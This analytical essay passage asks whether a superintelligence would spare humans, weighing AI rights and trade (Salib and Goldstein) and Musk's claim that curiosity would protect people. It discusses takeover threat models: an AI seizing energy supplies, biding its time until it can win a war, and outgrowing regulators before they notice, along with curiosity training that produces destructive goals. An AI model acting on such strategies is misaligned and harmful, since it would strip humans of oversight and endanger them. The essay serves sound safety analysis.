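War can break out even when both sides would gain more from trade. If one side expects the other to attack, its payoff is 1,000 if it attacks and zero if it waits. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to give them evidence that humans intend to trade.

They limit their claim to AI of "moderate power", which could harm humanity but might also lose a war against it. They think rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with almost no loss to itself. Trade would also fail if human labour lost its value, or if the AI was short of energy rather than chips. An AI short of energy, they write, would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

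Rights might even make things worse by postponing a war that humans could have won. An AI could use its earnings to become much stronger and attack once humans had no chance. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely, and would make them report to regulators. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that the AI would always lose something by attacking. This would raise *r*, the cost of removing people in the earlier inequality, without making people any more useful. But regulators would have to stop an AI before it became strong enough to ignore them, and they might not notice in time.

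In the online discussion *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage at producing something. If they don't, they might still live on a small share of a very rich economy, as Hanson's retirees do, but they would then depend on the law rather than on trade.

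Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The economist Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the Middle Ages. He attributes this partly to the Muslim merchants' overseas networks, which their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. A superintelligence could probably copy most of what humans do. However, the peace in those towns lasted for centuries after Muslims stopped dominating overseas trade, which suggests that institutions can last after the usefulness that first supported them is gone. But the two communities could still hurt each other, whereas humans might not be able to hurt a superintelligence.

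## Elon Musk's argument that humans are interesting

Thompson's superintelligence spares people because they produce something it can use. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, hopes that a superintelligence would keep people even if they produced nothing, because it would want to see what they did next. In 2023 he launched the AI company xAI with the aim of understanding the universe. In his view, humans would still have instrumental value as something to learn about, even if machines did every job better. Curiosity would give a superintelligence some reason not to wipe out humanity, but much less reason to keep eight billion people or treat them well.

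### What Musk has said

In July 2023 Musk said on Twitter Spaces that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity, Fortune (2023) reported. He also said that the best approach to safety he could come up with was an AI that tries to understand the universe, according to Dezeen.

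Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes two of his reasons in a reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk argued that programmers would have to choose whose morality to use, and that an AI that had learned what goodness is might flip to the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of such flips. He adds that if they did happen, a curious AI could flip too, and sterilize the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust.

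Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know where humanity is going. He argued that if it eliminated people, it would gain only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of identical robots and would lose the information associated with humanity. He stressed that these were probabilities, not certainties.

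He has repeated the argument since. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said of a truth-seeking and curious AI, "I think it will foster humanity", according to Cockatoo's machine transcript. He said much the same in August to the biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview that was broadcast that October and published in Chinese by TMTPost. He added that a future with humans on many planets would be more interesting than a universe without them. But he also told Isaacson that an AI vastly more intelligent than us probably wouldn't care about us, and might leave us alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle.

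These predictions differ because helping people settle other planets takes effort and attention that leaving them in their habitat does not. When Patel asked whether a chimpanzee reserve was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would remind it who its "daddy" was. This answer appeals to loyalty, and an AI could be curious about humans without being loyal to them.

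The argument has four steps.

1. Developers can build a superintelligence that values knowledge above everything else.
2. Humans are a source of knowledge, and nothing else would satisfy its curiosity better.
3. What it learns from living people is worth more to it than the matter and energy they use.
4. People can live well while it studies them.

### Making a machine curious

Musk's argument requires a superintelligence that wants knowledge for its own sake. Almost any superintelligence would want knowledge as a means to its other goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would study metallurgy, and would study humans for as long as humans could switch it off. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would value knowledge for itself by default. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out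 that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and expect that a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without anything like fascination.

Developers would therefore have to train it to be curious, and Alexander explains why it might learn a different goal instead. Suppose they reward an AI for acting curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by destroying the solar system, because only empty space would remain and there would be nothing left to find out. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, in which case it might forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated.

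Alexander also worries about a machine that measures interest by complexity, because random noise is more complex than people. Information theory supports him. If interest were measured in bits per character, random text would be more than four times as interesting as ordinary English. A random string of letters and spaces carries about 4.75 bits per character, while English carries roughly 1, because a reader can guess much of what comes next.

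In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained software agents by rewarding them for encountering things they failed to predict. The agents explored well, but when the researchers put a television showing random pictures in a maze and let an agent change the channel, it learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Researchers can avoid this by rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, since it can't get better at predicting random pictures. But such an agent stops being rewarded for studying something once it has learned all it can about it, and that could include people.

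Musk also expects a great deal from truth-seeking. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so being truthful about physics doesn't make someone safe to give power to. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a system will do physics within it, which explains how they could work there but doesn't answer the objection. Wernher von Braun understood physics well enough to design V-2 rockets that flew, yet thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building them.

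In 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. xAI could correct a chatbot afterwards, but it might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. If developers could install a precise kind of curiosity, they could presumably install concern for people instead, which would protect people much more directly.

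### More interesting than what

Musk usually says that humans are more interesting than rocks, which few people would dispute. But a superintelligence could turn the same atoms into many things besides rocks. When Patel raised this, Musk replied that a superintelligence would want variety as well as quantity, and that more copies of the same robot add little. Patel suggested that it could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, likewise asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't just make different kinds of AI.

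Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that a superintelligence that enjoyed studying minds could build new ones, and that for almost any set of tastes, the most fascinating possible mind would not be human. Alexander imagines that after studying humans for a thousand years, the superintelligence might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing and replace us with them.

Humans do have one advantage over anything the machine could make, because it didn't make them. A novelist can invent a town full of strange people and still learn things from a real village that he couldn't learn from the invented town. The lizard-people would partly reflect the machine's own choices, whereas humans are the only known example of a species that evolved high intelligence unaided. The machine couldn't replace that example with an invention if it wanted to know what nature produces.

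A superintelligence that found humanity interesting might still consider most individuals dull. In December 2026, Musk told Tablet Magazine that many people seem like "NPCs", background characters in video games who have only a few lines, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*. A superintelligence might find everyone's conversation limited.

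### How many people curiosity needs

Musk is right that keeping humans would take very little. An AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light would learn almost nothing more by taking Earth's tiny share. Even a weak interest in people could outweigh that loss, as could the slight kindness that Paul Christiano hopes for. In the earlier inequality, what humans contribute (*b*) would include the value of everything the AI learned from them.

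But the same reasoning applies to the number of people. If one more robot adds little to a trillion robots, one more person adds little to what the machine knows after studying a million people. Opinion polls show how quickly this happens. Suppose the machine wants to know what proportion of people have some trait, and examines *n* people chosen at random. The standard error, a measure of how far the sample is likely to be off by chance, is at most

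0.5 ÷ √*n*.

| People examined | Largest standard error | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | 0.005 percentage points | 1 in 80 |

Making an estimate ten times as precise requires a sample of a hundred times as many people, and the size of the whole population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A machine satisfied with a sample of a million people would not need 7,999 out of every 8,000, so it could keep humanity from going extinct and still let nearly everyone die.

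Rare people are harder to study by random sampling. If one person in a million has some unusual gift, a random sample of a million people has about a 37 per cent chance of missing everyone who has it. The machine could avoid this by examining everybody once and keeping the unusual people, but that would not give it a reason to keep everyone else.

The stronger reply is that much of what makes humanity interesting keeps changing, so nobody can estimate it from a sample. A perfect survey of everyone alive in 1800 would not have revealed jazz. New music, religions and political movements come from people influencing one another, and there is only one human history to observe. Eight billion connected people will also produce more surprises than a million would, so a machine interested in culture would have a reason to keep far more people than a pollster would need to survey.

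How long being interesting would protect people depends on what the superintelligence wanted to know. If it was interested in how societies develop in general, it could learn more by starting a hundred small ones under different conditions and comparing them than by watching ours. But it would need this particular humanity to find out what we would do next. Musk's question about where humanity will go is of this kind, and it is his best argument. Mowshowitz replies that the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". A machine that wanted only the answer could get it by ending humanity, so for Musk's argument to work, the machine would also have to enjoy finding out.

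A much more intelligent observer might also find our new ideas unremarkable. Developmental psychologists are very interested in how toddlers discover counting, but they learn no arithmetic from watching them. People could interest a superintelligence in the same way, at least until it could predict what they would come up with.

### Records instead of people

Nick Bostrom has suggested that records of an evolved species might have value to a superintelligence. One reason could be that it expected to meet aliens or machines they had built. Humans are its only example of an evolved species that went on to build a superintelligence, so their history might help it guess what others had done. This reason has an advantage over Musk's because it applies even to a machine with no curiosity for its own sake, such as a paperclip maximizer, which would still want to know what else it might run into.

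But an AI could keep records of us without keeping us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values its own history and preserves our brains in something like amber, or keeps a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations. Many of these would be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

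For now, a living person is by far the most energy-efficient accurate model of a person. If imitating a brain takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, the high estimate that Restrepo cites, a present-day supercomputer would need about 20 megawatts to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or one two-hundred-thousandth as much, although growing its food takes more. This advantage would disappear as computers improved. Simulating all eight billion of us would take a negligible share of the compute that Restrepo thinks an economy could one day have.

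A better reason to keep living humans is that a record covers only what its makers thought to include. The dodo died out in the seventeenth century, and its only surviving soft tissue comes from a single bird in Oxford. Zoologists would like to know how dodos courted and raised their young, but nobody wrote down much about it. A superintelligence that expected new questions might keep some living humans in case its scans had missed something. It could also freeze embryos, as seed banks store seeds, and raise people only when it needed them. That would preserve human biology but not a living human culture, because the people it raised would have no living humans to learn it from.

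None of this would save most people now alive unless a scan counts as survival. Even if aliens bought the scans and ran digital humans in a kind of zoo, Yudkowsky and Soares would not consider that a happy ending.

### Life as a specimen

Alexander replies to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is usually bad for the flies. A curious machine might find suffering as interesting as happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it chose to study human happiness, it would eventually finish. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

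People have harmed others in order to study them. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to see how the disease developed. It kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, because curing the men would have ended the study.

Musk's example of chimpanzees also gives his argument only mixed support. People have set up reserves for them, as he told Patel. But Africa's chimpanzee population has fallen from perhaps a million in 1900 to at most about 300,000 today, largely because people cleared the forests and hunted them. Scientists were fascinated by chimpanzees throughout this decline. American laboratories infected many of them with hepatitis because their bodies are so similar to ours, and the National Institutes of Health gave up its last research chimpanzees only in 2015.

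A machine that wanted to see how people behave naturally would have reason to leave them alone, since interfering would spoil the observation. People might then have a good deal of freedom, but they would have no protection from anything the machine was content to watch. When polio struck the chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania in 1966, Jane Goodall's team gave them vaccine in bananas because she cared about them. An observer who was only curious might have let the disease spread and recorded what happened. Few historians find the quiet decades of Swiss history as absorbing as the years from 1914 to 1945, and a nuclear war would also be interesting to a curious machine.

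Pets usually fare better than specimens. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. House cats get regular meals and veterinary care and generally live longer than wildcats, though their owners decide whether they breed and when to put them down. But curiosity doesn't produce the affection that protects cats. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer about a machine that wanted minds to study would also apply to one that wanted companions. It could design companions that suited it better than we do, much as people turned wolves into lapdogs.

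Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas nobody could call off a machine that had curiosity as its highest goal. Musk thinks people can't stay in control of anything so much more intelligent than they are, so he sees a machine with good values as the only hope. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that people could instead call for an international ban on building such a machine.
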